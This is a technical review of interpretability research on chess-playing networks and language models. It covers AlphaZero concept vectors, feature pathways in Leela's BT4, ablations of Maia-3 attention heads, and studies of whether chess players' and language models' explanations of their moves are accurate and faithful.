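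AlphaZero played 1,308 games against itself. The dataset kept 3,974 positions in which its policy and that of an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker, ranked different moves first. A search of each position supplied the chosen line and inferior lines from the same search tree. An inferior line had to fall short of the chosen one by at least 0.20 in value, by 10% in visits, or both.

If AlphaZero rates two lines equally, there may be nothing to explain about its choice between them. In one ending, it played a pawn move that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move" because Black could have kept trying to win without any risk. But AlphaZero rates all drawn continuations equally, so any concept that separated them would do so by chance.

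For each pair of lines, the researchers ran the network on the positions along both. Write *z*⁺ₜ for one layer's activations at step *t* of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ,ⱼ for the activations at the same step of an inferior line that branches off at step *j*. The concept vector *v* solves

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and } j$$

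The optimisation minimises the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, which sets most of them to zero. The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as each inferior line at every step. If the plan prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

In an invented example, a network represents each position with only two numbers, one for space and one for piece activity. It ranks lines by twice the space number plus the activity number.

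| Pair | Chosen line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 4) | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

As printed, the formula has a trivial solution, since a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint. The example therefore requires the chosen line to score at least 1 point more. For the first two pairs, this gives

$$v_1 - v_2 \ge 1, \qquad v_1 + v_2 \ge 1$$

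Adding the two shows that *v*₁ must be at least 1, so the smallest solution is *v* = (1, 0). A researcher would probably name this concept "space". That name is right for the first pair, where activity counted against the chosen line. In the second pair, the network scored the chosen line 3 points higher, and one of those points came from activity. The vector still leaves activity out because space alone is enough to separate the lines.

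The third pair breaks the rule because its chosen line has less space. This pair adds the constraint −*v*₁ + 3*v*₂ ≥ 1, which makes the smallest solution *v* = (2, 1). That vector separates all three pairs, but it is the network's preference, the formula it uses to rank lines. The vector alone doesn't show that space decided the first pair and activity the third.

In a real layer, each vector has 16,384 entries, but the published formula takes its constraints from the search of a single position, which gives at most a few dozen. With so few constraints on so many entries, some separating vector will almost always exist, whether or not it means anything.

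### Teachable and new

Schut and colleagues therefore discarded most of their vectors. The first filter tested whether a vector captured something useful in other positions. They searched for prototypes, which are new positions where the same vector also separates AlphaZero's chosen line from an inferior one. They then trained an early version of AlphaZero, the student, to imitate the final version's policy on some of the prototypes, and tested it on the rest. The student was the latest version whose top move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

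Any lessons from a stronger player might help a student, so a control group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published examples, students trained on prototypes did much better on new prototypes than the control group did. The prototype-trained students also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may simply have been good teaching material. This teaching test filtered out 97.6% of the concepts.

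The second filter was for novelty. The researchers passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. In layer 19, the last before the network splits into policy and value calculations, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857. The raw inputs spanned almost the same number of directions, 728 and 730 respectively. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games, no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 vectors would survive both filters.

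Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the second filter compares what happens in the games, not what the players understand. A grandmaster could understand an idea but rarely get to use it.

One surviving concept shows how hard these vectors are to name. In one of its prototypes, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, then retreats it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This works because the pawn move has weakened Black's king, and White would be lost if the pawn were not on h6. Another prototype of the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. The researchers describe the common idea as improving one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but say this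 may not fully capture it.

Schut and colleagues also linked the new vectors to human concepts that tend to appear in the same positions. This vector was linked to space and to recapturing material. But the resulting network contained 29% of all possible links, so a link is only weak evidence of what a concept is.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's main lines for those puzzles, without a description of the concepts, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The correct answer was always AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who found that move but gave incorrect reasoning got no credit, so the test measured reasoning as well as agreement with AlphaZero's choice.

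| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises, ties and falls must have a standard error of at least 0.32. With an error that large, the gain would probably still be real, but the estimate would be much less precise.

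All four grandmasters went through the same three stages, so there was no control group. They may have learned the specific concepts, or just that the answer was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think it is less likely to affect players who routinely search for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept. The experiments with student networks did include a control, and a larger study could copy it by giving some players equally difficult AlphaZero puzzles with no concept in common.

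### Readable concepts and important ones

A vector that separates one pair of lines may reflect something peculiar to that pair. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) learns many features together from pairs of game trajectories. He uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. The features seemed meaningful for the chess program's plans, and Poupart devised checks for spurious correlations. His analysis was mainly qualitative, so it is better evidence that people can interpret the features than that the features caused any choice.

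The layer a researcher examines also affects which concepts they find. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts. In the early layers, their best probes recognised well-defined concepts with 80–85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%, and guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the network's representations become increasingly alien as they become better suited to winning.

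We would also expect the drop if the network used human concepts and then discarded them. Because this network scores one move at a time, later layers can discard information about a knight outpost once a middle layer has used it to raise the estimated chance of winning, and keep only the estimate. A concept that fades before the output could therefore still have been a reason for the move. Removing the concept from an early layer and measuring the change in the estimate would help to settle this, but Lomasov and colleagues used only probes.

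They also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings are useless. The accuracy of their best method fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points, less than the 10–20% their abstract mentions. They take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they had trained these probes only on standard chess, so the probes themselves may have learned patterns specific to standard positions.

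Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Reykjavík University, 2024), compared how accurately probes can detect a concept with how important that concept is to a game-playing program. The two were only moderately correlated. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would mean that probe accuracy accounts for a quarter of the variation in importance. Ranking a network's reasons by probe accuracy would therefore be better than chance but often wrong.

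### Is the vector AlphaZero's reason?

Some of the evidence from Schut and colleagues does come from interventions. They took puzzles that people had sorted by strategic theme, found a vector for each theme, and pushed the network's activations *z* towards it:

$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

This increased the share of the theme's puzzles that AlphaZero's policy solved, especially for vectors that had also done well on new positions. So at least some of these vectors can influence the choice of move. But the best setting for *β* was 0.01. With *α* at 0.5, for example, the original activations shrink by half, and the added vector is only 1% as long as what remains. Some of the effect might come from the shrinking, although that would not easily explain why the vectors that did well on new positions had a larger effect.

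These themes were human ones, such as open files and knight outposts, so the result may not carry over to the new concepts. The activations for the new vectors also come from positions several moves ahead, which the network evaluates one at a time during the search. A concept that appears only in those later positions could help explain why the search chose a line, but it may be absent when the policy ranks the moves in the original position.

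A separating vector could also result from the preference. AlphaZero chooses lines that it evaluates highly, so any direction that encodes "this position is good" will tend to separate chosen lines from inferior ones, as (2, 1) did in the example. The teaching experiments are some evidence against this, because students trained on prototypes did better than students trained on random positions. If a vector encoded only the general preference, almost every position would qualify as a prototype, and prototypes should have been no better for training than random positions.

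Or the vector might mark a feature that good lines share but AlphaZero does not use to evaluate them. Prototypes chosen with such a vector could still teach a student or a grandmaster, because the moves in them are AlphaZero's real moves. Successful teaching therefore shows that a concept is a useful summary for the learner, but not whether it was one of AlphaZero's reasons for choosing those moves.

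Running the search again with the vector removed from the network's activations at every position in the tree could distinguish these possibilities. If the concept is a reason, the chosen line should lose much of its advantage in the prototypes and keep most of it elsewhere. If the vector encodes the preference itself, the advantage should shrink in nearly every position. If the vector is only a summary, removing it should affect the advantage no more than removing a random direction would.

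## Can the reasons for one particular move be traced through the network?

The concept vectors from AlphaZero describe what a network's preferred lines have in common. To learn why a network favoured one move in one position, a researcher has to follow the calculation from facts about the board to the move's score. Lin and colleagues tried this in BT4, the later Leela network. For each move they studied, they drew a "reasoning pathway", a diagram of the features that affect the move's probability and the links between them.

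### Splitting each layer into features

The attention and feed-forward steps of a BT4 layer both mix many considerations in the same numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for each step that imitates it using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

The substitute for a feed-forward step is a transcoder. It takes the list *x* of 1,024 numbers on one square and computes

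$$z = \operatorname{TopK}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z + b_D$$

The first formula gives a score to each of 16,384 features, keeps the 30 highest and sets the rest to zero. The second adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their scores, to approximate the output of the feed-forward step. A transcoder predicts a step's output from its input, unlike the sparse autoencoder that Poupart used, so its features describe what the step computes.

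For attention, the researchers used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa feature works like a very narrow attention head that carries only one number from each square. Its activation on square *i* is

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} A_{ij}\,(w \cdot x_j)$$

where *w* · *x*ⱼ is the number it reads from square *j*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to that square. Each term of the sum shows how much one square contributed. If most of a feature's activation on h7 comes from the d3 term, the feature is carrying information from d3 to h7.

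The training data consisted of 12.5 million positions, or 800 million squares, from games on Lichess. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, without knowing which kind of feature it was. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for single numbers inside the feed-forward step.

### Building a pathway

With two steps in each of BT4's 15 layers and 30 active features per square at every step, one position has 57,600 active features, counting a feature separately on each square. The researchers remove features one at a time by subtracting what each adds to the residual stream, let the rest of the network run, and measure the change in the probability of a move *m*:

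$$\operatorname{Eff}(f, m) = P(m \text{ without } f) - P(m)$$

In their main example, they kept the 200 features with the most influence on the move. They then removed each one in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. If a later feature's activation changed by more than 10%, they linked the two features in the diagram. Finally, they grouped features with similar meanings to make the diagram readable.

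The substitutes only supply the directions to subtract. BT4 still computes the move, so the measured effects are effects on BT4 itself, even where a substitute imitates its layer badly.

### A checkmate in second place

In the position that Lin and colleagues examine most closely, White's queen on h3, supported by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 (Qxh7+). BT4 gives this move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 (fxg7+) and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7 (Qxd7). This failure is unusual, since BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

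The table shows how several interventions changed the probability of the checkmate. The changes in log odds, calculated from the published probabilities, make the sizes of the effects easier to compare.

| Intervention | Probability of checkmate | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75% | – |
| Stop three bishop features from carrying information from d3 to h7 | 23.35% | −0.28 |
| Subtract those three features twice over | 0.7% | −4.05 |
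| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.32% | −1.37 |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% | +3.17 |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% | +3.31 |

The bishop features in layers 1, 7 and 8 all carry information about the bishop's control of h7 to that square. The bishop's control is a good reason for the queen move, since without it the king could take the queen. Blocking this information had a modest effect, perhaps because other features carry it too. The three features do duplicate one another. Their directions have a similarity of 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means identical, while random pairs average 0.17.

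The drop to 0.7% overstates how much the bishop's support contributed to the original 28.75%, because the experiment subtracted each feature's contribution twice. The first subtraction removes the contribution, and the second adds one of the same size in the opposite direction, which is different from a board where the bishop doesn't control h7. The result still shows that the network responds strongly along these directions.

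The intervention on the rook is easier to interpret. Black's rook on f7 guards the knight on g7, which blocks it from protecting the pawn on h7. A Lorsa feature in BT4's first layer marks g7 as guarded by the rook and is inactive on h7. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, which falsely marked the pawn as protected. Four later features on h7 disappeared, including one for queen checks near the enemy king. The activation of a layer 13 feature that marks squares where the queen or a rook can give checkmate fell by 31.5%. The probability of the mating queen move dropped to 9.32%, as expected if BT4's score for that move depends on whether the rook guards h7.

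### Why does a pawn on g2 matter?

Removing the feature for White's own pawn on g2 had the largest effect, even though that pawn seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate. The effect was almost the same as taking the pawn off the board. Lin and colleagues report the logits, so we can check whether the score of the mating move rose or the scores of other moves fell.

| Move | Original logit | Pawn feature removed | Pawn taken off the board |
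|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (checkmate) | 2.04 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| fxg7+ | 2.26 | −0.79 | −2.29 |
| Qxd7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | −1.42 |

Removing the pawn feature raised the mate's logit and lowered the logits of its two rivals. The first change alone would have raised the mate's probability to about 64%, and the second alone to about 72%. The pawn feature therefore counted against the mate and, more strongly, in favour of the other two moves.

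The feature represents a fact about the board, just as features in Othello-GPT represent who owns a disc. The reason must be something BT4 computes from that fact. Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn makes White's position look secure by guarding the queen on h3, and that this makes the network less sensitive to a quick win. They call this "strategic complacency". It resembles the late shift towards safety that Sandmann and colleagues found in T82.

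Their evidence for this explanation is much weaker than their evidence that the pawn matters. Removing the pawn feature lowered a later feature, on the queen's square, by 37%. That later feature responds to possible queen exchanges and tends to be stronger when the queen is protected. Lin and colleagues infer that BT4 then treats the queen as unprotected and becomes more likely to move it. But when they subtracted the queen-exchange feature twice over, the mate gained only 3.62 percentage points, compared with almost 62 points from removing the pawn feature. If their explanation is right, Qxd7 should also become more likely, since it moves the queen too, but its logit fell by 4.19, more than that of the pawn capture.

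They also tested a feature for checks threatened by an enemy rook or queen. When they removed the pawn feature, this threat feature moved from g2 to g7. Copying it to g7 on the original board lowered the pawn capture's probability only from 35.78% to 32.58%. The tracing found an early cause with a very large effect, but most of the route from the pawn to the three scores remains unexplained.

### Features for reasons and features for the choice

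The bishop, rook and pawn features are active in BT4's early and middle layers, and each can be described without mentioning the network's preferred move. For example, a researcher could check on the board whether the bishop controls h7 without knowing what BT4 will play. These features could be reasons for the move, or facts from which the network computes reasons.

In the last layer, Lin and colleagues found features that a researcher can describe only by referring to the network's output. One, the target feature mentioned earlier, marks the square where the top move lands. Another marks the square the top move leaves. That description fitted 88.0% of the feature's activations, but the feature was active on only 1.7% of all such squares. A third kind is active across the whole board when the value output is above 0.8, and so encodes an evaluation of the position.

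If the target feature follows its description here, it should mark g7, because the pawn capture is BT4's top move. Features for a queen checkmate are also active on h7. Someone who read only those features might wrongly expect BT4 to play the queen move, while the target feature alone would show BT4's top move but nothing about the checkmate.

The position would also be good for testing whether the target feature encodes the outcome of a comparison or only a high score. Because the logits for g7, h7 and d7 are so close, a feature that encodes scores would be about equally active on all three, while one that encodes the outcome would be much more active on g7 than on the other two. Once the pawn feature is removed, a feature that encodes the outcome should become most active on h7.

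### Do different moves have separate reasons?

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 shows "parallel reasoning", meaning that it works out different candidate moves mostly through different features. They took the 100 most influential features for each of the top two moves in a position, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one:

$$O = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

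| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Top move ahead by at least 80 points | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The overlap is higher for two moves by the same piece, as one would expect, because both depend on the activations of the square it leaves. But the measure has a problem. It ranks features by their effect on a move's probability, and a move's probability depends on every other move. If removing a feature changes the logits by small amounts *δ*, the probability of move *a* changes by approximately

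$$\Delta p_a \approx p_a\Big(\delta_a - \sum_b p_b\,\delta_b\Big)$$

In the invented position with three legal moves, suppose that one feature adds 1 to the rook move's logit and does nothing else. Removing it lowers the rook move's probability from 24.5% to 10.7% and raises the knight move's probability from 66.5% to 78.7%. The feature therefore seems to matter almost as much for the knight move, although it does not affect that move's logit.

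How this distorts the overlap depends on how the features are ranked. If each list contains the features with the largest effects in either direction, this feature could be on both lists, which would make the overlap too high. If each list contains only features that support a move, the overlap could be too low. When two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that raises one move's probability must lower the other's, so no feature could support both. The lists would then hardly overlap even if the network used the same machinery to score both moves.

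Some of the drop in overlap to 1.63% for confident positions may also come from noise in the runner-up's list. If the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points, the runner-up can have a probability of at most 10%. Lin and colleagues say they mainly study moves above 25% because less likely ones are more vulnerable to noise.

The overlap also counts every shared feature equally. The feature for the pawn on g2 changed the logits of all three leading moves by between 1.5 and 4.2. Two moves' pathways could share only this feature and overlap by about 0.5%, even though a single fact about the position would determine the choice between the moves.

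The links between features provide better evidence for parallel reasoning. In confident positions, removing a feature changed later features on the same move's pathway by an average of 67.1%, but later features on the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. These percentages measure changes in activations, not probabilities, so the competition between moves does not directly affect them. However, they depend on which features the researchers selected, and an average over thousands of pairs could hide a few strong links.

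The location of the features also supports the claim to some extent. By the last layer, nearly all the influence of the selected features is on the move's own two squares, so few of them can be lowering the score of a rival move on other squares. But in earlier layers the influence is spread across the board, and a feature such as the g2 pawn can affect several moves at once.

Ranking features by their effect on each move's logit would avoid most of these difficulties. With the present measure, it is reasonable to describe the late layers as "parallel", but it remains unclear whether the early layers are too.

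### A knight-fork detector that wasn't

In three informal forum posts from 2026, Litman measured effects on a move's logit while looking for the part of Maia-3 that recognises knight forks. He used the smallest version of the network, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers of eight attention heads, and set its rating input to 2700 to imitate very strong players. In the forks he studied, a knight attacks the king and queen together, and the opponent cannot capture the knight. The opponent has to respond to the check and so loses the queen.

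He first applied the logit lens to 500 such forks. In about 92% of them, the fork's logit first passed a threshold of 2.5 immediately after the attention step in layer 5 (counting layers from 0). To find out what this jump depended on, he edited the positions so that the same knight move attacked less.

| Move | Share first passing the threshold at that step |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | 92% |
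| Check only, with the queen deleted | 70% |
| Attack on the queen only, with the king moved away | 32% |
| Neither | 6% |
| The network's second-best move | 18% |

These controls ruled out the simplest alternative, that layer 5 is just where the best move emerges. After the queen disappeared, the knight check was still the network's top choice in only 172 of the 500 positions, but far more than 172 still made the jump at that step. The edited positions also suggested that the network assembles a fork from its parts. Litman calculated

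$$I = \ell_{\text{fork}} - \ell_{\text{check}} - \ell_{\text{queen}} + \ell_{\text{neither}}$$

which is zero if the check and the attack on the queen each add a fixed amount to the logit. It stayed near zero until the end of the network, where it rose to about 1.5. The toy network that adds its considerations would give exactly zero.

He then removed each attention head in layer 5. Removing head 5 lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, while removing any other head changed it by at most 0.14. Without head 5, the fork was no longer the top move in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head. These results suggest, but do not establish, that head 5 detects forks and that the network plays these moves because of what it detects.

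But every move in these tests was a knight move. The edits changed what the knight attacked but not which piece moved, so the results would look similar if the head helped score knight moves in general. The head's attention pattern also had the shape of a knight's moves. Litman raised this problem at the end of the second post, where early results showed that the head had no role in a pawn fork of the king and queen.

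The third post confirmed this with 250 pawn forks. Removing head 5 changed their logits by an average of only +0.10, although the tactic was the same. The post then looked at knight moves that were not forks. In the next table, a negative number means the head had raised the move's logit, and a positive number means it had lowered it.

| Knight move | Change in logit without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Top-ranked, creates a threat | −0.67 |
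| Top-ranked, quiet | −0.30 |
| Low-ranked, creates a threat | +0.27 |
| Low-ranked, quiet | +0.78 |

In the post's new description, head 5 is a "knight move auditor" that supports knight moves making real threats and suppresses pointless ones. Forks of the king and queen get the most support because they make the biggest threats.

The ablation in the second post correctly showed that head 5 matters greatly for knight forks, but the post misdescribed what the head contributes. In the sample, being a fork and being a knight move always occurred together, so ablation alone could not separate the two properties. Testing forks made by a different piece corrected the mistake.

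The new description may need correcting too. The post used the network's own ranking to sort moves, counting its top choices as good and moves ranked tenth or lower with a probability of at most 2% as bad. A head that raised and lowered knight moves' scores for any reason would tend to have raised the top-ranked ones and lowered the low-ranked ones. Sorting the moves with Stockfish would remove that circularity. One comparison in the post doesn't rely on the ranking. Among knight moves that attacked a piece without forcing a response, the head lowered the scores of attacks on a queen by 0.56 and attacks on a rook by 0.13, but slightly raised those of attacks on a pawn. This is consistent with the head responding to what a knight move attacks, but not obviously with it simply rewarding bigger threats.

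### What a pathway adds, and what it leaves out

We could predict BT4's move in the checkmate position from its target feature alone. But we could not learn from that feature that a guard on h7 would make the mate less attractive, or that removing a pawn on g2 would make BT4 find it. A pathway suggests which changes to try, and each change tests whether a candidate reason affected the move.

Tracing can also identify information that cruder methods only locate. Lin and colleagues traced a knight sacrifice on g6 that prepares a rook checkmate on h4, the same idea as in the look-ahead experiments on T82. Patching h4 had shown that something on that square matters. The traced pathway includes a group of rook-attack features on h4 and a Lorsa feature in the last layer that carries information from there to g6. It also includes the black pawn's guard of g6, which should count against the sacrifice.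 They present this case as a diagram, without the kind of interventions they used on the earlier checkmate example, so the interpretation depends more on the feature labels.

The substitutes do not capture everything the network computes, and at the worst steps they leave up to 40% of the variation in the output unexplained. The attention substitutes do less well in the middle layers, where much of the information about later moves travels between squares in T82. A consideration in the unexplained part cannot appear on any pathway, however much it affects the move. Removing features one at a time also underestimates the effect of a reason that several features represent, as with the three bishop features. In another position, BT4 correctly chose a difficult knight sacrifice on e5 with a probability of 42.7%. The pathway included several ideas that a strong player might mention, such as opening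 a file for a rook, but it did not explicitly show how the knights worked together.

The features' labels are also uncertain. The description "guarded along the rank by an enemy rook" fits 99.3% of that feature's activations, but the feature is active on only 23.8% of the squares that fit the description, so its absence from h7 is little evidence that BT4 represents h7 as unguarded. The intervention is better evidence because it shows what happens when the feature is present. Some features have no good label. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on two layers of Maia-3 and described 38 of its features, taken in arbitrary order. They marked six as not interpretable, and one seems to respond either to queenside castling or to a particular tension between pawns. They call their findings preliminary.

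Even an accurate pathway may apply only to the conditions in which the researcher traced it. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, returned to forks in a Maia-3 network with 16 heads per layer and varied only the rating input, from 700 to 2500. He removed every head at every rating, and calculated the average layer at which removal affected the move:

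$$\text{centre} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where *m*ₗ is the total size of the changes in the move's logit from removing each of layer *ℓ*'s heads in turn. For knight forks that were the top move at every rating, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved by between 0.52 and 0.55. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted, so part of the effect has nothing to do with tactics.

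This also complicates the earlier finding that a fork is the sum of its parts. In the edited positions, the shift for a knight fork was 0.86 layers, larger than the shifts for the check alone (0.40) and the attack on the queen alone (0.34) combined. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because one measures the size of a logit at a single rating and the other measures where in the network the influence lies as the rating changes. But they make it harder to say whether the network has one reason for a knight fork or two. Litman found that as the rating rises, deeper heads do more of the specialised work, while one shared head in an early layer contributes about the same amount throughout. The score for the same fork in the same position can therefore depend on different heads when the network imitates a beginner and when it imitates a master, even though the weights are the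 same.

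## Do players and language models report the reasons that moved them?

Leela can't explain its moves in words, but chess players and language models can explain their choices. If those explanations were reliable, researchers could avoid much of the work of tracing features through a network. Experiments that compare explanations with other evidence have found that the explanations can be wrong in several ways, even when the person giving them is sincere.

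### Chess players who kept looking at their first idea

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar first idea keeps someone from finding a better one. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) studied it by recording the eye movements of expert chess players.

The players had to find the shortest win in a position with two forced checkmates. One takes five moves and ends in a smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king trapped by its own pieces. The other is less familiar but takes only three moves. In a second version, one piece stands on a different square, so only the three-move mate works.

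Everyone who saw the first version quickly found the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by the same researchers, gives the results of an experiment with this position. The table shows how many players found the three-move checkmate and gives playing strength in standard deviations above the average player.

| Players | Strength | Both solutions available | Only the short one available |
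|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | +5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | +4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | +3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | +2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | +1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

With the smothered mate on the board, the experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it.

For the eye-movement experiment, the researchers showed each version to a new group of Candidate Masters. Again, nobody found the shorter solution in the first version and everybody found it in the second. The players shown the first version said they were looking for alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares and pieces of the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter solution.

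*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) also found that eye movements favoured the familiar solution. But when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually looked away from the features connected with it.

The players in the first study may well have given a correct reason for their answer, since the smothered mate works and they had seen this. They were mistaken about the search that followed. They intended to look for alternatives and believed they were doing so, but the first idea kept directing their attention. Eye movements are an indirect measure of thought, because a player can look at one square while thinking about another. But the difference in success between the two versions is hard to explain if the players were searching with an open mind.

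### Identical stockings and swapped photographs

Two experiments outside chess are often cited as evidence that people do not know their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right most often. None mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all said it had not.

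In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps, and some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had.

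These people's explanations could not have been right, but that doesn't show that people generally lack access to their reasons. Position may have affected the shoppers by determining which pair of stockings they examined last, if the last pair made a better impression. A shopper who said that this pair felt better would then have reported the impression correctly without knowing what caused it. Like the constant −0.25 in the toy network, position was a cause of the choice but hardly a reason for it.

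In the photograph experiment, people had to explain a choice with nothing at stake while looking at the wrong face. They may have forgotten the face they had chosen and described the one in front of them. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone remembers their reasons, but the experiment does not show that people made up their explanations when nobody had swapped the photographs.

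### Three ways for an explanation to fail

Suppose a language model plays the knight sacrifice on g6 from the earlier puzzle and explains that the rook can then give checkmate on h4. This explanation might be wrong about the position, if a black piece guards h4. It might be true but have had no effect on the choice, if the model plays every knight check against a cornered king. Or it might leave out an influence, such as a remark in the prompt that a grandmaster liked the move.

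A chess engine can detect only false statements about the position, and a false statement can still accurately report the reason for a move. For example, a model that plays a move because it mistakenly detected a fork reports its reason accurately if it mentions that fork.

*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured false statements in language models' explanations of chess moves. The models were given 325 positions, each with a move to explain to an intermediate player. GPT-5.4, a language model with access to chess software, split each explanation into small claims and checked them. In one explanation, a model claimed that a queen move to e4 centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to enter along the e-file. Only the first claim was true, because the queen did not attack b4 and a pawn blocked the e-file.

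For 125 of the positions, the researchers also checked how many points from expert commentary each explanation covered. Four models wrote explanations both with and without access to chess software.

| Model | Wrong claims, no software | Wrong claims, software | Expert points covered, no software | Expert points covered, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
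| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

Human players agreed with the judge 83–94% of the time when it marked a claim as wrong. They also found errors in many claims it had accepted, so the true error rates may be higher.

These results do not measure faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what produced an answer. The researchers supplied the moves, so the models had no decisions of their own to report. Access to software could make explanations more accurate without making them more faithful. Of 265 moves, 41 were clearly bad. Without software, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, most of which were not among the 41. With software, it criticised all 41 and only two others. The verdict in such a case may come from the engine's evaluation, and the model may then collect true facts that seem to support it.

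### Does the explanation fit the move?

An explanation of a chess move should at least point to that move rather than another. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether language models' explanations do this, using 200 endgame puzzles. The models chose moves and explained them, and Parfenova removed the explicit mentions of each move from its explanation. Another model then tried to guess the move from the position and the edited explanation.

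When GPT-4.1-mini did both jobs, it guessed its own earlier move 38–40% of the time and the puzzle's correct move only 6–9%. But it might have chosen the same move again from the board alone. Two other models guessed GPT-4.1-mini's move 6–10% of the time. Parfenova ran further controls with these two models on 50 of the puzzles.

| What the guessing model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
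| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and edited explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The full explanations identified the move mainly by naming it. The edited explanations helped very little, but the test may be too harsh, because both models failed to return a usable move more than half the time with those explanations, and because a genuine reason, such as stopping a pawn, may fit several moves.

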